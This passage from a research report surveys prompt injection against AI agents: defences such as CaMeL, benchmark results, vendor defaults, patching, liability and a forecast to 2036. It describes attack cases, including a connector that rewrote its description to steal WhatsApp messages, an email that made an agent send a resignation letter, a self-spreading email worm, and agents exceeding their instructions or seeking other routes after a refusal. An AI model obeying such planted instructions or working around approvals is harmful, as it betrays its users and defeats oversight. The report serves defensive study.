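4. The interpreter stores that text as a variable and keeps the tags attached. The planning model can refer to the variable by name but never reads its contents.
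5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the tags against rules about where data may go. The address came from your request and John is allowed to see your schedule, so the email goes out.

The attack fails because the program has no step that reads login codes, and nothing in the calendar can add one.

The rules in the last step matter when outside text supplies a value the program needs. If you had asked the agent to send the schedule to whoever organised your first meeting, the address would have come from the calendar. An attacker might then get the second model to return a different address, and without those rules the program would send your schedule there while still following its plan. The tag shows the address came from an untrusted source, so the interpreter can block the email or ask you first.

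Narisetty and colleagues give the published scores for CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of 97 agent tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks while under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and token count roughly determines the cost of running a model.

### What CaMeL does not cover

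CaMeL controls actions, so it doesn't stop an attacker from changing the content of a text. The malicious invitation could still cause the email to John to include a claim that a meeting had been cancelled. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, which is unsafe if the user has pasted in text from a malicious website.

CaMeL can also leak information indirectly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) points out that whether a rule blocks an action can depend on secret data, such as whether a bank balance exceeds a certain amount. CaMeL retries failed attempts in a loop that its data tracking does not cover. In principle, an attacker could recover the whole secret over many retries, one yes-or-no answer at a time. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two other indirect leaks.

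Even perfect tracking would not stop every attack. CaMeL's original tests recorded two attacks as successful. In one, a user asked the agent to make a payment according to a document that the attacker had altered. CaMeL's developers consider this outside its scope because the agent did what the user asked. The other was a false alarm, in which the agent had only quoted a hotel review containing the attacker's text.

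### Six ways to limit an agent

CaMeL is the most elaborate of six design patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. All six follow the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger harmful actions.

| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | very little through outside text |
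| Plan-then-execute | fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | change the contents of an email or other output |
| Map-reduce | uses a separate model for each document, which returns only a simple answer such as yes or no | get a document wrongly classified |
| Dual LLM | gives tools only to a model that never reads outside text | change values that the other model extracts |
| Code-then-execute (used by CaMeL) | writes a complete program before reading outside text | change values that the program uses |
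| Context minimisation | deletes the user's request before writing the answer | use any other text that the model still sees |

The map-reduce pattern would protect an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model checks each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker could use a malicious file to get that file sent to the accountants, but not to make the agent open or send other files.

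These patterns suit agents with narrow jobs. A customer service bot that only needs to link to an order or a settings page loses nothing by choosing from a fixed list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they depend on the current kind of language model.

The patterns don't suit tasks in which outside text has to guide the work. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) gives the example of an agent that fixes software bugs. The planning model needs the information in the bug report, but the dual LLM pattern prevents it from reading the report. The paper proposes passing the model only restricted types of data, such as a number or a choice from a list. This makes more tasks possible, though these types carry less information than a written report.

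### How much work can a protected agent still do?

Tests in 2026 mostly confirmed that these designs stop attacks, but the cost varied enormously.

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with two newer models. With its data-flow rules switched off, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with the other. With the rules on, it completed 37.5% with both. The rules were so strict that they made many tasks impossible. The sample is small, and the lower figure has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points, but completion fell with both models.

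Most of the security came from the fixed plan. Attacks succeeded in only 5 of 622 completed runs with the rules off, and in none of 588 with them on. On these tasks, the rules stopped the last 1% of attacks but cut the agent's usefulness almost in half. They would probably matter more against attackers who adapted to the fixed plan and tried to change the values it used, which this benchmark's ready-made attacks mostly did not do.

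Garby and colleagues also built a rival agent, Randori, that loses less. Its planning model can approve particular uses of untrusted data before reading any. If you ask it to pay a friend whose bank details are on a website, it can approve using them for that payment. Randori completed 65–75% of the tasks, depending on the model, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both cases, the user had asked it to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Computer-checked proofs rule out the kinds of tracking errors the researchers found in CaMeL, but the proofs can't protect a user whose planning model approves too much.

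Li and colleagues found a much larger drop in task completion. Their benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, combined with 28 attack goals to make 560 attack cases. In every task, the agent has to change its plan after reading something and follow at least one helpful instruction from an outside source. CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models tested, and no attacks succeeded. Without a defence, the three commercial models completed 52–60% of the tasks.

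CaMeL was almost certain to score zero on this test, because it writes its plan in advance and every task requires a change of plan. AgentDojo has the opposite bias, since only 6 of its 97 tasks require such a change. CaMeL's completion rate in everyday use would depend on how many real tasks require one. If half did, and CaMeL failed all of those but completed 77% of the rest, it would complete about 38% overall.

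DRIFT, a design that also plans ahead but can approve some later changes to the plan, did better on Li and colleagues' tasks. With the three commercial models, it completed 30–37% of the tasks, and 1–3% of attacks succeeded. Meta SecAlign, which relies on training, completed more of the tasks (55%) but let through 9% of attacks. These attacks were ready-made, however, and Nasr and colleagues had broken the same model 96% of the time with adaptive attacks.

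*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) is more optimistic, describing CaMeL's drawbacks as modest and likely to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Better planning should help with predictable tasks, because a good program can prepare for several possible outcomes. It helps less when the agent can't know what it needs to do until it has read a page.

It is also unclear how well these designs withstand attackers who adapt to them. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks every action against a set of permissions, and found that it cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. But this was a single hand-written attack on a small model, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have been weak. Progent also lowered the share of tasks completed from 45% to 27% and needed about 15 times as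 many calls to the model.

Controls outside the model do not always work. *INFUSE* (2026) tested two of them, Progent and a simplified version of CaMeL, on agents that type commands into a computer, and neither clearly reduced attacks. The only added defence that measurably improved security worked inside the model. The full CaMeL system was not tested because it would have been too much work to adapt, so the result does not apply to it. One likely reason the two controls failed is that a command line can do almost anything, so it is hard to write rules about which commands an agent may run that are both safe and useful.

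| Defence and test | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Successful attacks with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo (published result) | 84% | 77% | none within its scope |
| CaMeL's data-flow rules, banking tasks (Garby and colleagues) | 67–71% | 37.5% | none |
| CaMeL, changing tasks (Li and colleagues) | 52–60% | 0% | none |
| DRIFT, changing tasks (Li and colleagues) | 52–60% | 30–37% | 1–3% |
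| Progent, part of AgentDojo (Narisetty and colleagues) | 45% | 27% | 3–4% |

Parameterised queries had none of these drawbacks. Programmers changed how a site sent its queries, and the site kept all its features, though rewriting old code took years. Securing agents is more like blocking macros, which took away something that some users needed. General-purpose personal agents lose the most, because people buy them to handle tasks that nobody planned in advance.

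### First uses in products

Google has built part of this approach into Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a "User Alignment Critic", a second model that checks each action the agent proposes. CaMeL and the dual LLM pattern partly inspired this design. The critic sees a description of the action but not the web page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use for a task, and the agent is supposed to ask the user before making a purchase or payment.

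This design is weaker than CaMeL because the model that plans the actions still reads web pages, and the critic is a language model that can make mistakes. But it lets the agent change its plan as it goes. Parker calls indirect prompt injection an open challenge.

Microsoft offers a stricter system, but developers have to switch it on. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that Microsoft's toolkit for building agents could now label data and check the labels before each action. In Microsoft's example, an agent reads public reports of software bugs, and one report contains an instruction to post the contents of a secret file as a public comment. The agent may be fooled into opening the file, but the system labels the contents private and blocks the comment.

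The feature is still experimental. Once an agent has read something untrusted, the system normally treats the rest of its session as untrusted, which can block harmless actions. The system also treats any data source that a developer forgets to label as trusted, so one oversight can undo the protection, as it could with prepared statements.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a similar experimental option for the command-line version of GitHub Copilot, though the option does not yet cover all tools. It also explains that Microsoft wants to rely less on human approval because frequent requests make people less vigilant and agents less independent, which makes the agents less useful. Office users had also clicked through macro warnings because they saw them so often. Yet these systems often still ask the user when they can't determine whether an action is safe.

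### What would count as a fix?

David C would accept a fix that guarantees that a model never treats data as an instruction, whatever the input. CaMeL does not meet that standard, because its second model can still obey a hidden instruction. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) likewise says that even the strongest designs do not stop the model from confusing data with instructions. It adds that the field now broadly regards prompt injection as a problem to contain, and that OpenAI has publicly taken the same view as the NCSC.

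Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would accept a system in which an attacker can fool a model but can't use it to cause harm. In practice, they and David C want developers to do much the same thing. He recommends safeguards that don't depend on the model's judgement, and cites both CaMeL and the design patterns as ways to provide them.

For a forecast, it makes more sense to judge the whole system than the model alone, because an attacker who fools a model but gets no money, data or control has not succeeded. By that standard, agents with narrow, predictable jobs have had a structural fix since 2025, though few products use it. General-purpose agents still need a design that lets them change their plans after reading outside text without letting an attacker choose the new plan. DRIFT and Randori are early attempts, but with DRIFT the commercial models failed 29–44% of the tasks they could complete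 without it, and Garby and colleagues tested Randori only on banking tasks.

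## Which other patterns carry over to AI agents?

Earlier platforms often stayed easy to hack for years after someone invented a fix, so a better design for agents would not by itself determine how long they stay easy to hack. Six other patterns prolonged the problem or hid it. Three carry over to agents: users approve nearly everything, attackers arrive late, and attackers switch methods when one is blocked. The other three carry over only in part: safe defaults came late, old installations stayed in use, and regulation came late. The largest difference is speed, because AI now helps both attackers and defenders, though it helps less against prompt injection than against ordinary bugs.

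### Users approve what they are asked to approve

Office users clicked through macro warnings because the warnings were frequent and usually harmless. The same is true of permission prompts in coding agents. Many agents need the user's approval before they run a command or change a file, which can mean hundreds of prompts a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

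If one prompt in 100 were dangerous, a careful user would still approve 99%, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

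The testers had no files of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual, but that doesn't explain why they got worse as the session went on. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to run the study, since it wanted to replace the prompts with an automatic check that lets its agent work longer.

Outside evidence supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

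People who review agents' finished code also seem to become less strict over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) compared earlier and later reviews by 400 people. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The agents' code may have improved in the meantime, so habit may not explain the whole change. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns against reading repeated approval as trust, because it may come from fatigue or from wanting to get on with the work. Refusing may not stop an agent either, because agents are designed to look for another way to finish the task.

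Some attacks never trigger a request for the user's approval. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an April 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs. A connector, a small program that links an agent to an outside service, was presented as a source of daily random facts. It later changed its own description to include instructions for the agent. The agent then sent the user's WhatsApp messages to an attacker, using a WhatsApp tool that the user had already approved.

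This pattern carries over in full, and approval prompts give little reason to expect agents to become safe. Users do pay more attention when the question is worth asking. They reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action.

### Which protections are on by default?

In 2016, Office had a setting to block macros in files from the internet, but Microsoft didn't make it the default until 2022 because some customers needed macros. Agent developers face the same conflict between security and usefulness, and they have resolved it differently from product to product.

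| Agent | Default in 2026 | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (from August) | a model checks risky actions and blocks those it judges dangerous | add a sandbox, or turn off the checks |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (June) | commands run in a sandbox without network access, and searches use stored copies of web pages | allow network access, or turn off the sandbox and the prompts |
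| ChatGPT | live browsing and agent features are available | turn on Lockdown Mode, which disables them |
| OpenClaw, a free agent that people run on their own computers (February) | tools run directly on the computer unless a sandbox is on | turn on the sandbox |

Codex has the strictest default of the four. The agent must ask before it uses the network or changes files outside the project folder, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The network rule blocks the easiest way to send stolen data out. Being able to send data out is one of the three conditions for data theft in Willison's "lethal trifecta". A programmer can do a lot of work offline, so the restriction causes little inconvenience.

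A personal assistant needs network access to book a flight, so ChatGPT's strict setting, Lockdown Mode, is optional. OpenAI says most users don't need it. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting for organisations in February, and personal accounts began to get it in June. It turns off agent mode, live web access and in-depth research. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that a hidden instruction in an uploaded file can still distort an answer, because the setting only limits how data can leave.

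OpenAI also puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some features that use the network. Like the macro warning, the label leaves the decision to the user. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain that safe defaults are usually preferred because most people never change the settings a product comes with. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* (2026) describes a protection that depends on users changing those settings.

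Claude Code's new default is meant to avoid the conflict by having a model make the judgement instead of the user. Anthropic switched it on for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. Like the second model in Google Chrome, the checking model is never given the web pages or files that the agent has read. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study of paid testers.

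The filter still misses some actions, though. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later attacked the filter with made-up cases, and it missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it.

A separate test by Trajectory Labs gives some idea of how much automatic review helps against prompt injection. The company tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each on several models. On OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with Codex's own automatic review, a cut of about 70%. The results for three Claude models are less informative. No attacks worked on them with automatic review, but only about two in 2,160 (0.09%) worked without it, so the test could hardly show any benefit.

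Safe defaults have come sooner for AI agents than they did for Office, but mainly for coding agents. Strict defaults would most limit the consumer agents that read strangers' email and spend money, and for those agents safe defaults are still slow to arrive, as they were in Office.

### Who can update an agent?

In the earlier histories, the slowest stage was getting changes to users, and that stage may almost disappear for the most widely used agents. A change to Office once took two or three years to reach most computers. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace the model or add a safeguard for every customer at once, as Microsoft did when it repaired EchoLeak. Anthropic announced Claude Code's new default on 7 August and began applying it a week later.

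Nobody can do this for software that people run themselves. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet almost every day for a year to find servers running the model-hosting program Ollama. For each of five known flaws, they identified the addresses running a version without the fix and checked them again in February 2026. Depending on the flaw, only 0.43–2.90% had upgraded, 30–65% no longer appeared in the scans, and the rest still ran a vulnerable version. The most common version over the whole year dated from 2024.

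The owners of these servers were especially careless, because they had left them open to the internet. Some of the servers that disappeared may have been upgraded and moved to a new address. Ollama only serves a model, which may or may not be part of an agent.

In the scans, the share of servers without one fix fell from 55% to 24% in seven months after the fix came out, mostly because new servers with newer software replaced old ones. Owners replace cameras and routers much less often. Even among servers, the share exposed to an older and more serious flaw rose slightly, from 7.9% to 9.3%, because people kept setting up new ones with old software.

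Agents that run on people's own machines have similar problems. OpenClaw was designed to be used from the owner's own device, but *ASTELD* (2026) cites checks from late March 2026 that found about 500,000 copies reachable from the internet. Attackers could take over more than 15,000 of them through known flaws. United Nations University's *From laptop to organization* reports 135,000 exposed copies in early 2026, so the total is uncertain.

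Connectors add another layer that no AI company controls. Many follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) studied 53 flaws in such connectors. Developers fixed some of them, taking 37 days on average, while the unfixed ones had been public for an average of 92 days. Even after a fix, users still had to install the new version.

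A company that builds its own agent on an older model is in the same position, since it has to test and adopt the newer model itself. Some old installations will therefore remain in use, while the typical consumer's agent stays current. Central updating can spread a fix faster, but only after someone has developed one.

### Why attackers have mostly stayed away

Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that the lack of real attacks was unsurprising, because few people used agents and there was little money in attacking them. As a made-up example, suppose a criminal sends a million emails. An ordinary phishing message that fools one reader in 1,000 claims 1,000 victims. If 1% of recipients have an agent that reads their mail, a hidden instruction that hijacks one such agent in 100 claims only 100 victims. It would claim more victims than phishing only if more than 10% of recipients had an agent.

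The calculation wrongly assumes that the criminal has to choose. Adding hidden text to an email they are already sending costs attackers almost nothing, so they may start well before the break-even point.

Self-spreading attacks depend even more on adoption. As Brodt and colleagues describe, researchers have already built an email that makes an assistant copy the malicious text into the messages it drafts. Such a worm grows only if each infected agent infects more than one other on average:

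contacts emailed × share with a vulnerable agent × chance of success > 1.

If the worm tried 50 contacts, as the Melissa virus did, with a 10% chance of success, it would die out unless more than 20% of contacts had a vulnerable agent. Hooked on Mnemonics' *Agentic AI Security* similarly argues that agents already have the trust and connections a worm needs, and that only density is missing.

Attacks so far fit this account. Google searched an archive of the public web for hidden instructions and found mostly pranks and experiments by individual site owners, without the more advanced methods that researchers have published. The number of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive leaves out the major social media sites, where an attacker could reach more agents. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports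 that the security company Forcepoint found the same wording on several unrelated sites, which suggests that some people are using shared tools.

At least one large business has sent instructions to other people's agents too. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud sent agents prompts asking for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company called this an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop.

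Several changes could end the quiet period. Adoption is growing fast, and the attack tools criminals are developing could bring in less skilled attackers. Attackers could also turn to agents if other targets become harder to exploit, as they returned to macros after Office's other bugs became harder to exploit. The delay carries over to agents, but fast adoption will probably make it shorter than the 10 to 15 years it lasted for personal computers.

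### Where attackers would go next

If prompt injection became difficult, attackers could still attack the ordinary software around the model. Of the 53 connector flaws, 27 were operating-system command injection and two were SQL injection, a type of flaw first described 28 years earlier. The average repair changed about 200 lines of code, and four of 41 repairs left the flaw exploitable.

A popular new agent can contain many such bugs. According to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), researchers filed 470 security reports against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, about six a day. A high count can reflect close scrutiny as well as bad code, and 73 of the reports came from one coordinated audit. The largest groups of reports concerned the parts of OpenClaw that receive messages from outside and pass them on.

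Attackers can also bypass the model by putting malicious code in add-ons. United Nations University reports that 12% of the add-ons in OpenClaw's marketplace contained malicious code. Other attackers may find a connector that lets anyone use its tools without a password or any other credential. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found some of these among the 414 internet-reachable connectors it audited in July 2026.

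Older web flaws also return. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) surveys how language models can bring back cross-site scripting. Developers who carefully escape visitors' comments may forget to escape a model's answer. An attacker who can get a script into that answer can then run it in the reader's browser.

If prompt injection were fixed, attackers could switch to only some of these routes, because others depend on it. An attacker often reaches a bug in a connector by getting the model to pass the connector a harmful value, and 40 of the 53 flaws took effect when the agent used a tool. A defence that stopped the model from following strangers' instructions would protect those connectors too, except where outsiders can contact them directly. The pattern still carries over, because agents would have security problems even without prompt injection,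 though vendors could patch most of the remaining ones.

### Who pays when an agent is hijacked?

If a hijacked agent sends your savings to a thief, the thief is liable but may be impossible to find. The loss then falls on you, your bank, the company behind the agent or the developer of a connector. Legislators wrote most of the relevant law with other situations in mind.

Courts and lawmakers have at least rejected the idea that an AI system can take the blame. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and dismissed the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Neither the ruling nor the law settles how to divide the loss between a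 user and a vendor when a third party hijacks the agent.

Contract law tends to favour the seller. Nearly every US state has adopted a model law under which software can make a binding contract on a person's behalf, even if no human reviewed it. Vendors usually limit their liability in their terms of service. American banking rules protect customers from unauthorised transfers, but it is unclear how these rules apply when a customer gave an agent access to the account and an attacker then misused that access.

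The European Union has gone further. A 2024 directive requires its members to apply new product liability rules from 9 December 2026. The rules cover software, don't require the victim to prove negligence, and let courts count poor security as a defect. They compensate for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for purely financial losses or breaches of privacy. Stolen money and leaked email are the most likely results of a prompt injection, so many victims would get nothing under the rules. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

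From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act's rules on defaults and updates should also cover agents that people install. But the act may not cover some purely online services, and it largely exempts open-source software that earns its developers no money.

This pattern carries over only in part, because some rules for agents are arriving before any mass harm, whereas California's law on connected devices took effect more than three years after Mirai. AI companies also have a better reason to act than the makers of cheap cameras, because a subscriber who loses money can cancel. But vendors won't pay the full cost of insecure default settings as long as the law leaves most victims to bear their own losses.

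### Is the same history running faster?

Hooked on Mnemonics argues that agents are repeating the history of computer security, but faster. Early personal computers let any program overwrite any other, and defenders relied on recognising known viruses until processors and operating systems began to separate programs. Today's filters for prompt injection resemble those early defences. The post predicts that agents will also get the later remedies, and sooner than personal computers did.

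Some stages have clearly become shorter. Researchers published CaMeL less than three years after prompt injection got its name, and vendors can change a default within a week. Other stages may not shrink. Second Thoughts points out that when Windows 95 came out, engineers already knew how to build a secure operating system, and Microsoft only had to move its users to one. A secure design for agents still has to be invented, at least for general-purpose work.

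AI could speed up both attackers and defenders. SmarterArticles quotes Check Point Research's finding that AI "now does the hands-on work inside live intrusions". The article also mentions a developer who used AI to write VoidLink, an 88,000-line program for controlling hacked computers, in under a week. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's researchers as saying that attackers have begun to automate their work with agents, which makes each attack cheaper. These reports don't show how much faster the typical criminal has become.

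Whether agents count as badly exploitable depends on what attackers of ordinary skill can do. If criminals can rent an expert's ability from an AI company, ordinary attackers can carry out attacks that once needed a specialist. A defence that would have been good enough in 2020 may then no longer end the period in which agents are badly exploitable.

Defenders can use the same tools. AI agents have already helped find memory flaws in Rust's standard library. Models might also do some of the work of proving that code is correct, which can rule out a whole kind of error instead of patching one bug at a time. Williams-King and colleagues count such proofs as one of only two lasting solutions to memory corruption.

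For ordinary bugs, it is hard to say whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. A defender with early access to a strong model can find and fix flaws before criminals find them. But an attacker can use a new ability the same day, while a fix helps only those who install it. Even if AI cut the time to fix a connector from 37 days to one, owners as careless as those of the Ollama servers would hardly benefit.

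Faster repair helps much less against prompt injection because there is no faulty line of code to change. When a developer fixes an ordinary bug correctly, the input that triggered it never works again. Retraining a model only makes it less likely to follow a malicious instruction. Christodorescu and colleagues write that a model-based guard might correctly refuse 99% of forbidden requests, but attackers would use the remaining 1%. They think building provable defences on such a component may be impossible.

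Proofs have a related problem. To verify a library, somebody has to state exactly what it must never do, such as read memory outside its own area. Nobody can write an equally exact rule for which sentences in an email an agent should obey, because that depends on what its user wants.

AI can still help with the ordinary software around the model. Garby and colleagues have already used computer-checked proofs for the part of their agent that tracks untrusted data, and AI models could make such proofs cheap enough for commercial products. AI may also help researchers invent a better design. But a proof can only guarantee that the software enforces its rules, and it is harder to find rules that stop an attacker but still let the agent do its work.

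## How long should AI agents be expected to stay badly exploitable?

A general assistant that can read your email and make payments has about an 80% chance of still being badly exploitable at the end of 2028. That chance falls to a little under 60% at the end of 2031 and about a third at the end of 2036. The figures are much lower for an agent with a narrow job, and higher for one that people build themselves on a downloaded model. These estimates are original to this report. They start from the four histories and add four adjustments, which readers can change.

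### From the base rate to a forecast

The estimate counts from 2026, when agents reached ordinary users. Counting from 2025, when programmers adopted them, would give the same results, because the constant-rate model doesn't depend on a platform's age. The results do depend on typical agents still being badly exploitable today. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) describes a review of 100 agents in live use, of which only 11% withstood a single hostile document.

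In the histories, platforms stopped being badly exploitable three times in 64 years, a rate of 4.7% a year. With no adjustments, that rate implies a 91% chance that agents will still be badly exploitable at the end of 2028, 79% at the end of 2031 and 63% at the end of 2036.

Before adjusting the rate, it helps to split the 64 years at the point where a structural fix became available.

| | Exploitable years before a fix existed | Exploitable years after |
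|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 6 | 11 |
| Macro malware | 4 | 17 |
| Phone permissions | 5 | 5 |
| Connected devices | 0 | 16 |
| Total | 15 | 49 |

About three quarters of the older platforms' exploitable years came after someone had invented a fix. That period should be shorter for AI agents, but the fix will probably take longer to invent.

The first adjustment accounts for weaknesses that vendors fixed quickly, which are missing from the historical record. Adding two such cases of three years each, as in the earlier check, gives 5 endings in 70 years.

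The next step halves the 49 years after a fix to 24.5, because the company behind a hosted agent can update every customer within days. A larger cut would be too optimistic, because slow delivery caused only part of the delay on earlier platforms. Microsoft, for example, took six years to make its macro block the default.

This estimate doubles the 15 years before a fix to 30, because general-purpose agents still have no adequate design more than four years after researchers described the problem. On the older platforms, a fix became available less than four years after mass adoption on average, and makers of connected devices had one from the start. AI may speed up the search for an adequate design, which is a reason not to raise the figure further.

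The last adjustment multiplies the yearly rate by 1.3, because vendors are training models to resist these attacks and the results are improving. *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor's test of agents doing office work, found that the attack success rate fell from 33.3% on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% on its successor, GPT-6 Astra, and from 91.4% to 33.3% between two versions of Grok.

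Those figures alone would justify a multiplier well above 1.3, but tests get harder as attackers learn. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model, presumably because the set of attacks had changed. Kahneman and Tversky's rule also favours staying close to the class average when the details of a case are poor predictors of the outcome.

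| Step | Endings | Years | Yearly rate | End of 2028 | End of 2031 | End of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four histories | 3 | 64 | 4.7% | 91% | 79% | 63% |
| Add two forgotten quick fixes | 5 | 70 | 7.1% | 87% | 70% | 49% |
| Halve the years after a fix | 5 | 45.5 | 11.0% | 80% | 58% | 33% |
| Double the years before a fix | 5 | 60.5 | 8.3% | 85% | 66% | 44% |
| Multiply the rate by 1.3 | | | 10.7% | 81% | 58% | 34% |

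The halfway point is about six and a half years away, in mid-2033.

We do not adjust the base rate for several patterns from the histories. Users approved dangerous requests on the older platforms too, so the base rate already includes this behavior. New laws may help, but nobody has measured their effect. AI may help both attackers and defenders, and it is unclear which it will help more.

None of the four weaknesses ended early, so assuming a constant rate may overstate the chance of an early end. The 2028 figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

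### Changing an adjustment

The whole calculation fits into one formula:

yearly rate = c × 5 ÷ (15a + 49b + 6)

Here a is the time it takes to find a fix and b is the time the fix takes to reach users, both relative to the past, and c is the effect of better training. The forecast uses a = 2, b = 0.5 and c = 1.3. The 5 and the 6 include the two forgotten cases, so a reader who rejects those cases should replace the 5 with 3 and drop the 6. The chance that agents are still badly exploitable after s years is exp(−rate × s).

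| Version for a general assistant | End of 2028 | End of 2031 | End of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four adjustments | 81% | 58% | 34% |
| Without the forgotten quick fixes | 87% | 70% | 49% |
| Without faster delivery (b = 1) | 86% | 68% | 47% |
| Without the longer wait for a fix (a = 1) | 75% | 49% | 24% |
| Without better training (c = 1) | 85% | 66% | 44% |

The longer wait for a fix is the only adjustment that raises the chances, so they would be lower without it. The formula assumes that the problem eventually ends. If there is a 20% chance that it never will, the three figures rise to 85%, 67% and 47%.

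### Three kinds of agent

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that OpenAI's automated attacker found against the company's general-purpose browser agent. A malicious email in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's boss. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI then trained a new version of the model against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

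Narrow agents can avoid most of this danger. A narrow agent here lacks at least one of the three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta (sensitive data, untrusted content and outside communication) and can't spend money or delete anything important. In April the research company Gartner (2026) advised companies to treat any use that combines all three conditions as a "no-go zone". Suitable designs for narrow agents have existed since 2025, so there is no wait for a fix and *a* = 0.

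Some narrow agents already look safe, such as a customer service bot that can only choose from a fixed list of links. But few products use these designs, so the forecast starts from an 80% chance that the typical narrow agent is badly exploitable today. That figure is a judgement, and so is b = 0.5, because a company that builds its own bot has to adopt a safer design itself. With b = 1, the chance for 2031 would be 44% instead of 28%.

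Self-built agents have neither central updates nor a vendor's safeguards. VentureBeat reports that without Anthropic's safeguards, an attacker who adapted to the model hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts in a browser. People who build on a downloaded model have to add safeguards themselves, and the model is often less resistant to attack. In PromptArmor's test, attacks succeeded about half the time on two downloadable models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 2% to 10% of the time on the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and built the test to defeat the latest models, so the gap between models is more informative than the exact rates. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) also found that all three downloadable models resisted adaptive attacks less well than Opus 4.8.

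Newer downloadable models aren't reliably safer either. Kimi K3.1 Pro (50%) did worse than the earlier Kimi K3 (31%). The forecast for self-built agents therefore leaves out the training adjustment.

Attackers also don't need to develop a separate attack for each model, because one that works on the most robust model will often work on agents built on weaker ones. Gray Swan retested 2,679 successful attacks on 13 models. Those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust of the 13, worked on each of the other models 44–81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against weak models rarely worked on strong ones.

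| | Narrow agent | General assistant | Self-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a fix (a) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Delivery of the fix (b) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Better training (c) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Yearly rate | 21.3% | 10.7% | 5.9% |
| Badly exploitable today | 80% | assumed | assumed |
| End of 2028 | 52% | 81% | 89% |
| End of 2031 | 28% | 58% | 75% |
| End of 2036 | 9% | 34% | 56% |

By the end of 2031, a self-built agent is more than two and a half times as likely as a narrow one to be badly exploitable. A company that can split its work among several narrow agents does not have to wait for general assistants to become safe.

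### A check that ignores the histories

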